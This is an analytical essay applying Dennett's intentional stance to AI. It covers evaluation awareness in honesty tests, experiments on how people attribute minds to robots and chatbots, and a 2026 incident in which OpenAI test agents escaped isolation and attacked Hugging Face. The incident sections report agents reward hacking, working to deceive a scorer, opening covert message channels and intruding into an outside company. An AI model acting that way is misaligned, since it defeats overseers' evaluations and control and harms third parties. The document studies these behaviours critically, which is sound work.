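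Language models make the line between means and ends harder to draw. Strasser and Wilby (2023) hold that current machines have nothing to contribute about ends. But a language model will compare ends when asked, and it may refuse an order because of its purpose. Even if those ends come from its training, a user who expects the model never to object to a user's ends will be surprised when it declines to write a phishing email.

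Dennett became more worried about his own method near the end of his life. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he warned about "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for humans online. He compared making them to counterfeiting money, which societies have always punished severely because it destroys the trust they depend on. The blog Crooked Timber quotes his explanation that we are so easy to fool because our inclination to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

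In 1971 Dennett treated the stance as a choice, so a chess player who stopped getting good predictions from it could give it up. If people can't help taking it towards a fluent machine, the machine's makers can exploit that tendency, and the stance's predictive success no longer protects the user. A machine posing as a person may behave predictably for weeks before it asks for money. Dennett's warning and the pragmatic case both require that people know when they are talking to a machine. They differ on whether knowing is enough, since Dennett thought that even experts feel drawn to take the stance.

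### When good behaviour is weak evidence

Trust may be unjustified even when it turns out well. Starke and Ienca give the example of a patient who follows an AI system's advice on medication because the system is convenient. The system happens to be trustworthy, and he gets the right drug, but someone who chooses by convenience will follow a bad system just as readily. They therefore ask what a user's trust is based on, and distinguish evidence about how the system reasons, if anyone can follow its reasoning, from evidence about how it behaves under proper testing. When nobody can follow how a system works, trust has to depend mostly on testing.

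An X-ray system processes a scan the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model might behave differently during a test. Tests of a model's honesty often involve an invented company and a convenient opportunity to be dishonest, and a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing may recognise the setup. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves honestly when it recognises a test, the result shows that it can identify the honest response, but not how it will behave when it doesn't think it is being tested.

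Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be always honest or honest only when it recognises a test. A model of the second kind cheats half the time when it doesn't recognise a test. The model passes all 20 tests the developer runs.

| Share of tests such a model would recognise | Chance that it passes all 20 | Probability that the model is honest, given 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 in a million | 99.9999% |
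| 50% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 36% | 74% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

If such a model would recognise every test, the developer learns nothing from the 20 passes. If it would recognise nine tests in ten, the developer needs about 270 passes to match the evidence that 20 would give if it recognised none. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the model. If the model can recognise all the tests by the same feature, running more of them won't help. The observer in the corridor had the same problem when the reward was always on the right.

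In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that models often wrote in their reasoning that they suspected they were being tested. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness reduced the models' covert misbehaviour. Signs of it became more common over the course of one experimental training run at OpenAI. Counting these remarks gives only a rough measure of awareness, since a model could recognise a test without writing that it had, or suspect one during ordinary use.

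A model that behaves better in a test may be continuing the text as a well-behaved assistant under examination would, without plotting anything. The developer has the same problem whether or not it is plotting, because the good behaviour depends on the model believing it is being tested, which it won't believe in ordinary use. A bad result can also be misleading. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may steal from a bank account in it because it treats the money as imaginary.

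In Dennett's terms, the second step of the procedure, attributing beliefs, has gone wrong. The developer predicts the model's behaviour from the beliefs it ought to have in the story, such as that the company is real and nobody is watching, but the model may be acting on the belief that the story is a test. Better disguised tests would help, and so would finding a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks whether it takes a situation to be real. A developer can also monitor the model in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, but by the time the developer finds a failure there, it may already have cost a customer her savings.

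## Experiments on how people attribute minds to robots and chatbots

Dennett warned that even experts can hardly resist the intentional stance. This is a claim about what people do, whether or not they are right to do it. Psychologists have tested such claims mostly with robots, and more recently with chatbots, by recording how people explain a machine's behaviour or whether they follow its advice.

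### Three photographs and a slider

The best-known test comes from *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019). Each item has three photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child. In an example reproduced in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019), iCub receives three coins and then looks at them. A slider below the photographs runs from one explanation, that iCub thinks it deserves more, to another, that iCub is counting. The slider starts in the middle, and participants drag it towards the explanation they find more plausible.

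The researchers convert the slider's position on each of the 34 items into a score from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), then average the scores. The questionnaire is now usually called the InStance test. The first 106 participants, all Italian speakers, had a mean score of 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side of the midpoint. The averages for single items ranged from 10.07 to 78.16.

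People also disagreed about the same photographs. The standard deviation was above 30 points on all but two items, which is large on a scale of 100. Among the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above, and single answers tended to fall near one end of the slider or the other. So the mean of 41 comes mostly from averaging answers that strongly favored one story or the other.

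Marchesi and colleagues showed that the mean score of 41 was significantly above zero. This is a weak test, since the mean would be zero only if every participant pushed the slider all the way to the mechanical end every time. The result supports their modest conclusion that people sometimes prefer a mental explanation of what a robot does, but without a human score for comparison, it doesn't show whether 41 is high or low. The researchers tried photographing a person in the same scenes, but participants thought the person looked robotic and found the task very strange, probably because people rarely explain human movement by the calibration of motors.

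The mechanical explanations were also hard to write. Before the study, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 draft pairs.

In the item with the coins, someone who says that iCub is counting may already be treating it as an intentional system, because counting coins is about the coins and Dennett's standard for aboutness is low. Another item explains the robot's movement by saying that it "was unbalanced for a moment". That describes a fault, which the design stance can't predict. A low score therefore shows that someone rejected the sentences that described the robot in mental terms, but not that they took the design stance in Dennett's sense.

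### Alone or in company

Only nine of the 34 items averaged above 50, and eight of those nine show a person with the robot. The thirteen scenes with people average about 50, and the other twenty-one about 35. Marchesi and colleagues reported no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they had tested whether participants who gave one social item a higher score also tended to give the others higher scores. Answers to the social items can be uncorrelated even if most people score those scenes higher than the solitary ones.

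The difference became the basis of a revised test. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the 34 items to 353 French speakers and dropped two that 23 of them had called confusing. They then removed items that didn't fit well with the rest until 12 remained, six showing the robot with people and six showing it alone. The mean scores were 50.78 for the robot with people and 30.62 for the robot alone. In a second sample of 135 people, they were 49.19 and 28.35.

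Spatola and colleagues suggest that an interaction is more complex than a solitary action, so people use beliefs and desires to explain it more simply. This is close to Dennett's reason for using the stance. But the scenes with people may also just make it easier to imagine motives for the robot. One item asks whether iCub lost its balance or was trying to look at an opponent's cards, and it could not cheat without an opponent. The researchers admit that this item also involves a moral judgement, which may affect the answers.

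They also admit that the slider treats mechanical and mental explanations as opposites, though the two may not be. Suppose a participant thinks iCub's cameras turned towards the cards because its program was looking for a way to win. This participant accepts both explanations and can only leave the slider near the middle, where someone with no idea would also leave it.

The revised test measures how people see iCub in particular as well as their general tendency to attribute minds to robots. People with higher scores also attributed more agency to iCub on a separate questionnaire, with correlations of about 0.4. In the second sample, participants filled in that questionnaire about a different robot, and the correlations fell to 0.22 for the scenes with people and 0.08 for the scenes without.

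### The same act by a person and a robot

A study can compare robots with humans if it drops the mechanical explanations. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 Swedish-speaking students pictures of eight events in a kitchen. The cook was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Both were called Ellis, and the captions were identical: Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, burns the cake, lies about having cooked the dinner, and so on.

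The students rated the woman's and the robot's behaviour as almost equally intentional, at 4.14 and 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7. They thought the woman had somewhat more control over what she did (4.61 against 4.08). They also judged how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each event, including a conscious goal and a personality trait. Their ratings for the woman and the robot differed significantly in twelve of these 56 comparisons.

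The ratings of intention nearly tied overall because the differences for good and bad events offset each other. The students rated the four good events as more intentional when the cook was the woman (5.40) than when it was the robot (5.00). Given the overall averages, the bad events must have averaged about 2.9 for the woman and 3.3 for the robot. (In one passage Thellman and colleagues report the opposite for most of the bad events, but their averages don't fit that.) The students also found a goal a more plausible cause when the robot, rather than the woman, burned the cake (2.3 against 1.4) or broke a glass (2.5 against 1.6). These ratings are all low, so few students thought the robot had meant to do it, though they were slightly less sure that it was an accident than they were with the woman.

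People leaned towards mechanical explanations of iCub, but the students here treated robot and human alike. One reason may be that they had no mechanical explanation to choose, since none of the seven causes mentioned a motor or a program. The captions also described Ellis in mental terms, so a student who read that Ellis lies, or is happy to be in the kitchen, had to grant Ellis a mind before answering the first question. Schellen and Wykowska add that people who judge pictures and written scenarios are considering an idea of a robot, and may react differently to a robot in front of them.

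### Watching the robot move

Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021), in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, had people watch the real iCub robot before taking the InStance test. The robot appeared to play solitaire on a laptop and occasionally looked across at a second screen showing videos. In one session it reproduced head and eye movements recorded from a person, and in the other it repeated a single pattern. After each session participants answered half of the test items while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort.

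The robot's behaviour made almost no difference to the average score, which was 43.80 after the machine-like session and 43.44 after the human-like one. All 34 people with usable data had seen both behaviours, so the first session may have influenced their answers after the second.

In another analysis, the researchers left out 13 people with middling scores, which left 12 who favoured mental explanations and 9 who favoured mechanical ones. They also counted only which side of the slider each answer fell on. This time people did choose mental explanations more often after the human-like behaviour. In the group that favoured mechanical explanations, pupils were wider when an answer matched the behaviour the person had just seen. The other group showed no significant pattern.

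Marchesi and colleagues suggest that the mechanically minded participants made an effort to take the robot's movements into account. This is possible, but the evidence comes from nine people. The researchers had expected effort to come from a clash between the robot's behaviour and a person's usual way of explaining it. Yet pupils were also wider when mechanically minded people watched a machine-like robot and gave a mechanical answer, a case with no such clash. Marchesi and colleagues also suggest that people who favour mental explanations may be less inclined to think hard. Spatola and colleagues found the reverse in their much larger sample, where people who said they enjoyed complex problems gave slightly more mental explanations.

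### Watching films with the robot

A stronger change in the robot's behaviour had a clearer effect. In *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) repeated in Singapore an experiment first run in Italy. Participants took half of the InStance test, watched three short documentary clips beside iCub, and then took the other half.

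The robot greeted some participants, asked their names, looked them in the eye and invited them to watch the clips, then acted sad, awed or happy in response to the clips. With other participants, it announced that it was calibrating itself, repeated the same movements and beeped.

| Country | iCub's behaviour | Mean score before | Mean score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.72 | 54.08 | +12.36 |
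| Italy | Machine-like | 43.41 | 44.97 | +1.56 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.77 | 48.62 | +5.85 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.89 | 43.01 | −0.88 |

Scores rose significantly only with the human-like robot. The rise in Singapore was about half the rise in Italy, but the difference between the countries was not significant. The two Singapore groups had average ages of about 35 and 43, though their scores before the films were close.

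This experiment gives much better evidence about when people adopt the intentional stance than a single questionnaire score does, because the researchers changed the robot's behavior and saw participants' answers change. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the greeting, eye contact, voice or emotional reactions mattered most. We also don't know how long the effect lasts, because participants took the second half of the test right after watching about four minutes of film.

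An experimenter controlled the robot's greeting from out of sight, and an actor had recorded the voice. Participants who sensed a mind behind the greeting were therefore right that there was one, but it was a person's rather than the robot's.

### What an answer commits someone to

Edoardo Datteri, a philosopher of science who works on robotics, has raised two objections (in 2023 and 2026) to treating such answers as evidence of the intentional stance. One is that people can talk about a robot's beliefs without holding that it has any. Thellman and colleagues make a similar point with a Donald Duck film. Viewers understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks who want his pancakes without concluding that he exists. Similarly, a participant who drags the slider towards "iCub thinks it deserves more" may only be describing the story in the photographs.

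This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to conclude from InStance scores that people think robots have minds, but not for Dennett's early account, which didn't require the attributed beliefs to be real.

Datteri's other, more fundamental objection is that people can attribute beliefs and desires without assuming rationality, whereas Dennett's intentional stance requires that assumption. For example, a participant may think that iCub stares at the coins because it is greedy, confused or bad at sums, without reasoning from what it ought to believe and want.

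The tests also ask people to explain what has already happened, so a person can choose the mental explanation every time in the InStance test without predicting anything. To find out whether people use the stance for prediction, researchers could give a robot a goal and some information, ask participants what it will do, and then change the information. Participants who take the stance should change their prediction to whatever action now makes sense for the robot's goal.

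Other ways of detecting the stance have problems too. Schellen and Wykowska describe a study in which people met a remote-controlled chair and then had to say which of Dennett's stances they had taken. This method assumes that they understood his terms and could accurately report their own thinking. In another study, children put rubbish into mobile bins that moved towards litter and bowed. The researchers took this as a sign that the children attributed intentions to the bins, but a child could also have learned what the movement was for, as one learns what a button does.

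In a third kind of study, people play a game for money against an opponent they believe is either a person or a computer. They cooperate less readily with the computer. But these studies compare a human opponent with a machine, and don't show that people who think they are playing a person have taken the intentional stance towards a machine.

People know that a social robot is a designed artefact, yet they are willing to interact with it as if it were an agent. In a 2023 commentary, Walter Veit and Heather Browning argue that this is consistent, because people can take either Dennett's design stance or his intentional stance towards the same robot. They were responding to Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer, who hold that people treat social robots as depictions of characters, much as an audience treats a puppet. On Veit and Browning's account, someone can thank a robot for its help and then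 look for its off switch without changing their mind about what it is.

This account fits the way people answered the InStance items. Individual participants switched easily between mechanical and mental explanations from one scene to the next. But the account doesn't predict when people will switch, so researchers need experiments like the one with the films.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice

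A guest who thinks that a booking assistant has a mind may or may not follow its recommendation. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured both things in 410 American adults. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population, such as Colombia or Germany. After each answer they saw ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. (The choices really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the advice.)

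Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The states fell into two groups, which the researchers call intelligence (such as planning, memory and reasoning) and experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt). The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

When ChatGPT seemed to disagree with them, participants gave way 58 per cent of the time. Those who rated its intelligence higher gave way more often but, after controlling for those ratings, participants who rated its capacity for experience higher gave way somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine with emotions to be volatile or biased. They also note that the quiz was factual, and that a capacity for feeling might count in a chatbot's favour on a question about relationships.

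Participants also answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT is conscious. Those who thought this more likely said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more willing to take its advice in the quiz, where the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). It therefore helps to measure what people do, because asking only about trust would have suggested that people who see consciousness in a chatbot rely on it more.

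These findings don't show that attributing intelligence to a chatbot makes people follow its advice, because the researchers didn't change what anyone believed about ChatGPT. People who already rely on it may come to think of it as intelligent, or enthusiasm for technology may lead to both.

### More trust or better-placed trust

Even if attributing intelligence increases trust, that trust may not be better placed. Participants' first answers in the quiz were right 62.7 per cent of the time, and the advice was right 62.5 per cent. The advice differed from participants' first answers on about 15 of the 40 questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so one of the two was right whenever they differed. Because their overall accuracy was so similar, the advice must have been right in about half of these cases.

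A participant who always took ChatGPT's advice would therefore have finished with 62.5 per cent, on average, and one who never took it would have finished with 62.7. The actual result was 63.1, which was not a significant improvement. Participants who received more accurate advice were no more inclined to accept it. To benefit, they needed to tell good advice from bad, and a general view of ChatGPT's intelligence wasn't enough for that.

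Experiments that give a machine human features can get closer to identifying causes, and Colombatto and colleagues cite several. Adam Waytz and colleagues found in 2014 that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. These features had nothing to do with how well the car drove, so they did not justify the extra trust. Ewart de Visser and colleagues reported in 2016 that people were slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes. This is useful if the mistakes are rare, but if they are typical, people will rely on a bad adviser for longer.

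In 2019 Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp also found a difference between stated trust and behaviour when people cooperated with an artificial agent. Making the agent more human-like affected what people said about trusting it more than whether they followed its advice, which depended more on how accurate the advice was. That is reassuring, but these people had repeated chances to see how good the advice was, and someone who asks a chatbot one question about a medicine does not.

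A human-like voice can also make a machine seem cleverer and more capable of feeling. The quiz results suggest that these two impressions may have opposite effects on whether people take the machine's advice. If they do, an experiment that changes only the voice measures only their combined effect.

### Changing how people think of chatbots

Researchers can change how a chatbot is described without changing the chatbot itself. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 470 people, using short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models. Because the videos were randomly assigned, this is evidence that the description changed the attributions.

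Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found no such effect in a study of 529 people. Whether a news story described the models in human terms or with a computational metaphor made no difference to the minds people attributed to them. Stone presented this as a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a full report. The results may also be compatible. Telling people that a chatbot can be a companion suggests a relationship they could have with it, while changing the metaphor in a news story may only reword something they already have a view on. His participants did have views on ChatGPT, rating it above infants, animals and robots but below adults for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience.

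Experiments can also vary how the chatbot talks. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,530 American adults a mock language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and that called itself either "I" or "The system". They compared four generations, and the youngest, aged 18 to 26, responded differently from the others to both changes. It is unclear from a single study whether this is because these people are young or because they grew up with such machines. Either way, it is a reason for caution about the robot experiments, since the participants in the kitchen study, the pupil study and the revision of the InStance test had average ages between 22 and 24.

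## What researchers gain from intentional language and why it troubles them

Researchers who build and study AI systems also describe them in terms of beliefs and desires, and some of their colleagues have objected to this since the 1970s. These critics worry that researchers who use such language assume what they should prove, attribute human motives that nobody has shown to exist, and obscure the choices of the people who made the machine.

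### Hopeful names for program parts

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, then at MIT, criticized programmers for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what they hope parts of a program will do. A programmer who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does part of what we mean by understanding. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had caused needless excitement, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

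The delivery robot does well on this test, because its store of beliefs would still guide its choice of route if we renamed it G0034. (Bridewell would rather improve the machines until the names fit.)

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to mental language even for ordinary programs. In a 1985 talk, *On Anthropomorphism in Science*, he recalled leaving a lecture when the speaker began a sentence about two parts of a computer network with "When this guy wants to talk to that guy". Dijkstra argued that programmers who put themselves in the place of a component start following events one by one, and soon there are too many possibilities to follow. Two components that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways. He wanted programmers to prove that a design works whatever the order.

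The network engineers in Shoham's example said that one processor "knows" something about another, but they avoided this problem because their definition of "know" let them prove results for all the cases at once. Dijkstra's objection is a good argument against imagining oneself as a processor, but it doesn't apply to mental terms that someone has defined.

In a 1988 essay, *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science*, Dijkstra also wanted people to stop saying "bug" and say "error" instead. "Bug" suggests that a mistake crept into the program while the programmer wasn't looking, when the programmer put it there.

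### Chimpanzees, schemers and goats

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) applied McDermott's worry to research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, studied video recordings and concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been following his teachers' signs.

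Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in research on AI scheming as in earlier research on ape language. Researchers in both fields attribute human traits too freely, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. Summerfield and colleagues want research on scheming to continue, but with more rigor. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will hide a mistake from its user. Before calling this scheming, a researcher would want to know how often the model writes such things when it has nothing to gain by hiding the mistake.

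According to IBM (2026), Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, peer-reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years and found that 57 per cent started from the assumption that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that studied such traits, 77 per cent concluded that the models have them.

These figures come from papers that one person happened to review, not a random sample of the field. IBM also gives no rule for deciding when a paper assumes a trait, so the 57 per cent may include papers that merely use phrases like "the model reasons about the problem". IBM jokes that an experiment tends to confirm whatever its author assumed, but two overall percentages can't show this. That would require comparing papers that made the assumption with papers that didn't, because if 77 per cent of both groups found human-like traits, the assumption made no difference.

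De Wynter also used the map editor of the strategy game *Age of Empires II* to build logic gates in which goats carry the signals. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. He then described the goats in the vocabulary of AI papers, saying that they cooperate and pass on information. The parody is fair criticism of anyone who would describe a single gate this way, but it is weaker as an argument about language models, because a system can be worth treating as an agent even if its parts are mindless. The cells in Dennett's imaginary chess machine are mindless too, yet treating the machine as a chess player saves trillions of calculations.

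Freire and colleagues suggest that grammar makes intentional language a hard habit to break. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker. They also repeat McDermott's charge that experts who talk this way beg the question by implying the understanding or agency in dispute. Researchers keep using such language partly because it is brief, and partly because it helps them predict what will happen next and lets outsiders follow what happened. A break-in during the summer of 2026 tested all of these claims.

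### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. To measure the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI switched off some safeguards and ran the models in environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it compares in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models.

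The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, mostly ones with tasks that turned out to be impossible, found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 active on the message board as the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part.

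Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours of starting. It gave them the correct answer to any task, but they didn't just submit the answers, because they believed the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never ran that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers alone.

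Instead they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. METR believes this made up most of their activity on the board in the day or so before the attack. It concludes that the attack grew out of this work, and that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. They hoped to find records of other test runs on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked.

Dennett's four steps work well here. According to the agents' instructions, any other approach would fail, and the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect a check, so they ought to have believed there was one. If we add a desire to pass, it makes sense that they would try to deceive the scorer instead of handing in the answer. The false belief is also easier to attribute here than with the old chess program that gave away its pawns, because anyone who had read the instructions could have thought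 of it.

One goal and one mistaken belief therefore explain much of what hundreds of agents did over several days. Dennett had this kind of shorter description in mind when he called a pattern real.

METR admits that some of its evidence is open to the objection about Washoe's water bird. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out interesting passages. About 5 per cent of the attackers had run on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR warns that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The central finding, that the agents kept working when they already had the answers, is safer because it doesn't depend on any one passage.

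### Reward hacking

In its technical report, OpenAI explains the same events mostly from the design stance. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task as its designers intended. A model learns to do this if training rewards it for results and its methods sometimes go undetected. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

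OpenAI found that cheating and probing for unintended tools both became more common during the training runs behind the research model. It had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. Some models learned to improvise other channels when they didn't have the tool, and training reinforced that too.

These tendencies mattered under the conditions of the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, since they rarely gave up and had longer to look for other routes.

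OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's report describes agents that went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. METR thinks that solutions mattered less to them than the scorer, and notes that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. Those agents would have had little reason to look for solutions.

### If the agents had known how scoring worked

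A motive is worth arguing about if it affects what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Suppose they had known from the start that the scorer checked only the answer. Whether they wanted to find out how the scorer worked or to get the solutions, we would expect them to have submitted the answer they had worked out and left Hugging Face alone. A model that had only acquired a habit of poking around when its task is blocked would have kept poking around. Telling the two motives apart would require changing the circumstances in other ways.

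| What the agents know | If they attacked to learn about the scorer | If they attacked to find solutions | If they were repeating a rewarded habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer looks only at the answer | They hand in the answer and don't attack | They hand in the answer and don't attack | They go on probing |
| The scorer reads the record, and they know exactly how | They work on getting past the check and don't attack | They attack | They go on probing |
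| Hugging Face holds scoring records but no solutions | They attack | They don't attack | They go on probing |

Nobody has reported running these experiments, and running them now would be difficult. METR couldn't query the research model, and OpenAI says it has deactivated the model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it.

METR describes an agent that had set up a small experiment to learn about the scorer, at some risk to its own task. Shortly before finishing, it reasoned that the evidence for its existing answer was more than 90 per cent strong, and that the experiment could do it more harm than good. It removed the experiment and handed in its work. The intentional stance would lead us to expect an agent to weigh what it might learn against what it might lose, and a fixed habit of probing doesn't explain this behaviour. But this is one transcript, which Summerfield and colleagues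 would rightly call an anecdote.

Someone who prefers the design explanation could reply that training taught the models to take whichever route looks most likely to earn the score, which is more flexible than a habit. This also implies that better-informed agents would have handed in the answer. But to derive that prediction, we have to say what the agent is trying to earn and what it expects the scorer to check, which amounts to attributing a goal and a belief.

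The design explanation does better on other questions. It leads us to expect less cheating if developers stop rewarding it, remove impossible tasks or shorten the time allowed. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. We might have guessed the direction of this change from the intentional stance, since the instructions give the agent more information about what its operators want, but we could not have guessed its size.

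### "Civilizations"

Many people learned of the incident from *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, an account by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose interviews are popular in Silicon Valley. Olson recounts in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that Patel wrote of a conspiracy, speculated about the agents' frustration, and described the shutdown of an agent as a kind of death. He compared two of the coordinating agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Patel answered critics that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" for behaviour that is hard to understand without them.

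A columnist in Mint called Patel's account a superb explanation because it made a complex technical incident immediately clear to a lay reader. The same columnist also thought it a trap, because readers would attribute human motives to the agents that they didn't have. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI systems can be conscious, criticised the account too. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sides with Seth, objects to phrases such as "giddy with excitement", and would have preferred something closer to an air-crash report. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the real explanation of the "swarms" relatively mundane.

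Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that nothing the agents did required loyalty or a fear of death. One could describe a virus in Patel's style, she says, but we are less tempted to because viruses don't use words. She also objects to saying that the agents "wanted" an answer key. Yet her column opens with agents that deceived their human overseers, and it is hard to see how anything could deceive without aiming to create a false belief. The Mint columnist holds that the agents were only finding the shortest path to passing their evaluation. But they took several days longer than the shortest path, which was to hand in the answer on the first evening, and we need their mistaken belief to explain why.

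The philosopher Raphaël Millière separates useful intentional descriptions from the rest by asking whether they compress the behaviour and whether they support counterfactuals, that is, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. "They believed that the scorer would read their records" meets both tests. "They were excited" does much worse, because it adds nothing to the prediction that the agents will join in. METR reports that agents expressed great excitement on finding the board, and quotes one exclaiming in capitals, but a model trained on human writing may well produce such a line when playing someone who has found company.

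The word "civilization" is partly apt. It leads us to expect a division of labour and customs that newcomers adopt, and METR found both. Some agents assigned work to others, and a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier ones had invented. "Organisation" would have worked as well, without the association with Alexander. "Fall" is misleading because it suggests a cause inside the group. Activity dropped mainly because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. The investigators don't know why they stopped, but the cause appears to be technical.

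The reported sacrifices are a harder case. Some agents ran experiments that were almost certain to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Patel's language suggests devotion to the group. Many of these agents, however, believed that they had already spoiled their records and would fail anyway, so they didn't need much loyalty to take the risk. One that others talked into such an experiment reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". The agent that removed its experiment could still pass, and it declined the risk. On the other hand, METR describes agents that helped without benefiting themselves, and credits them with a general inclination to help their peers. Measuring that inclination would require counting how many of the agents that expected to pass gave up their chance for the others.

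### Does predictive success settle it?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words. He points out that agents sacrifice themselves, work for the collective, and divide into planners and workers, and he thinks the human-like view explains all of this without further theory. He isn't claiming that the agents are conscious. We can say that Amazon wants something, or that the chess program Stockfish is protecting its king, without settling what goes on inside either.

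This is right about Stockfish, but the argument about the agents is weaker, because Goedecke's list also includes agents that argued or refused to cooperate. If being human-like explains both cooperation and refusal, it didn't predict either. People do both, and we can usually tell which to expect only when we know what the person believes and wants. Goedecke was also explaining behaviour that was already widely known. He does cite writing from 2009 that arguably predicted coordinated and self-sacrificing agents, which is stronger evidence. He concedes, though, that his opponents' failure to foresee capable agents is weaker evidence about whether agents are human-like.

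Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict what a system will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. The strong kind is bad metaphysics and also leads to bad predictions. Few people would break into another company over a practice test, so someone who thought of the agents as human would have expected them to stop. Cheung borrows a definition of "want" from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who means only outward behaviour that we can reasonably think of as fulfilling aims. Because this definition leaves out feelings, it avoids most of what Olson objects to.

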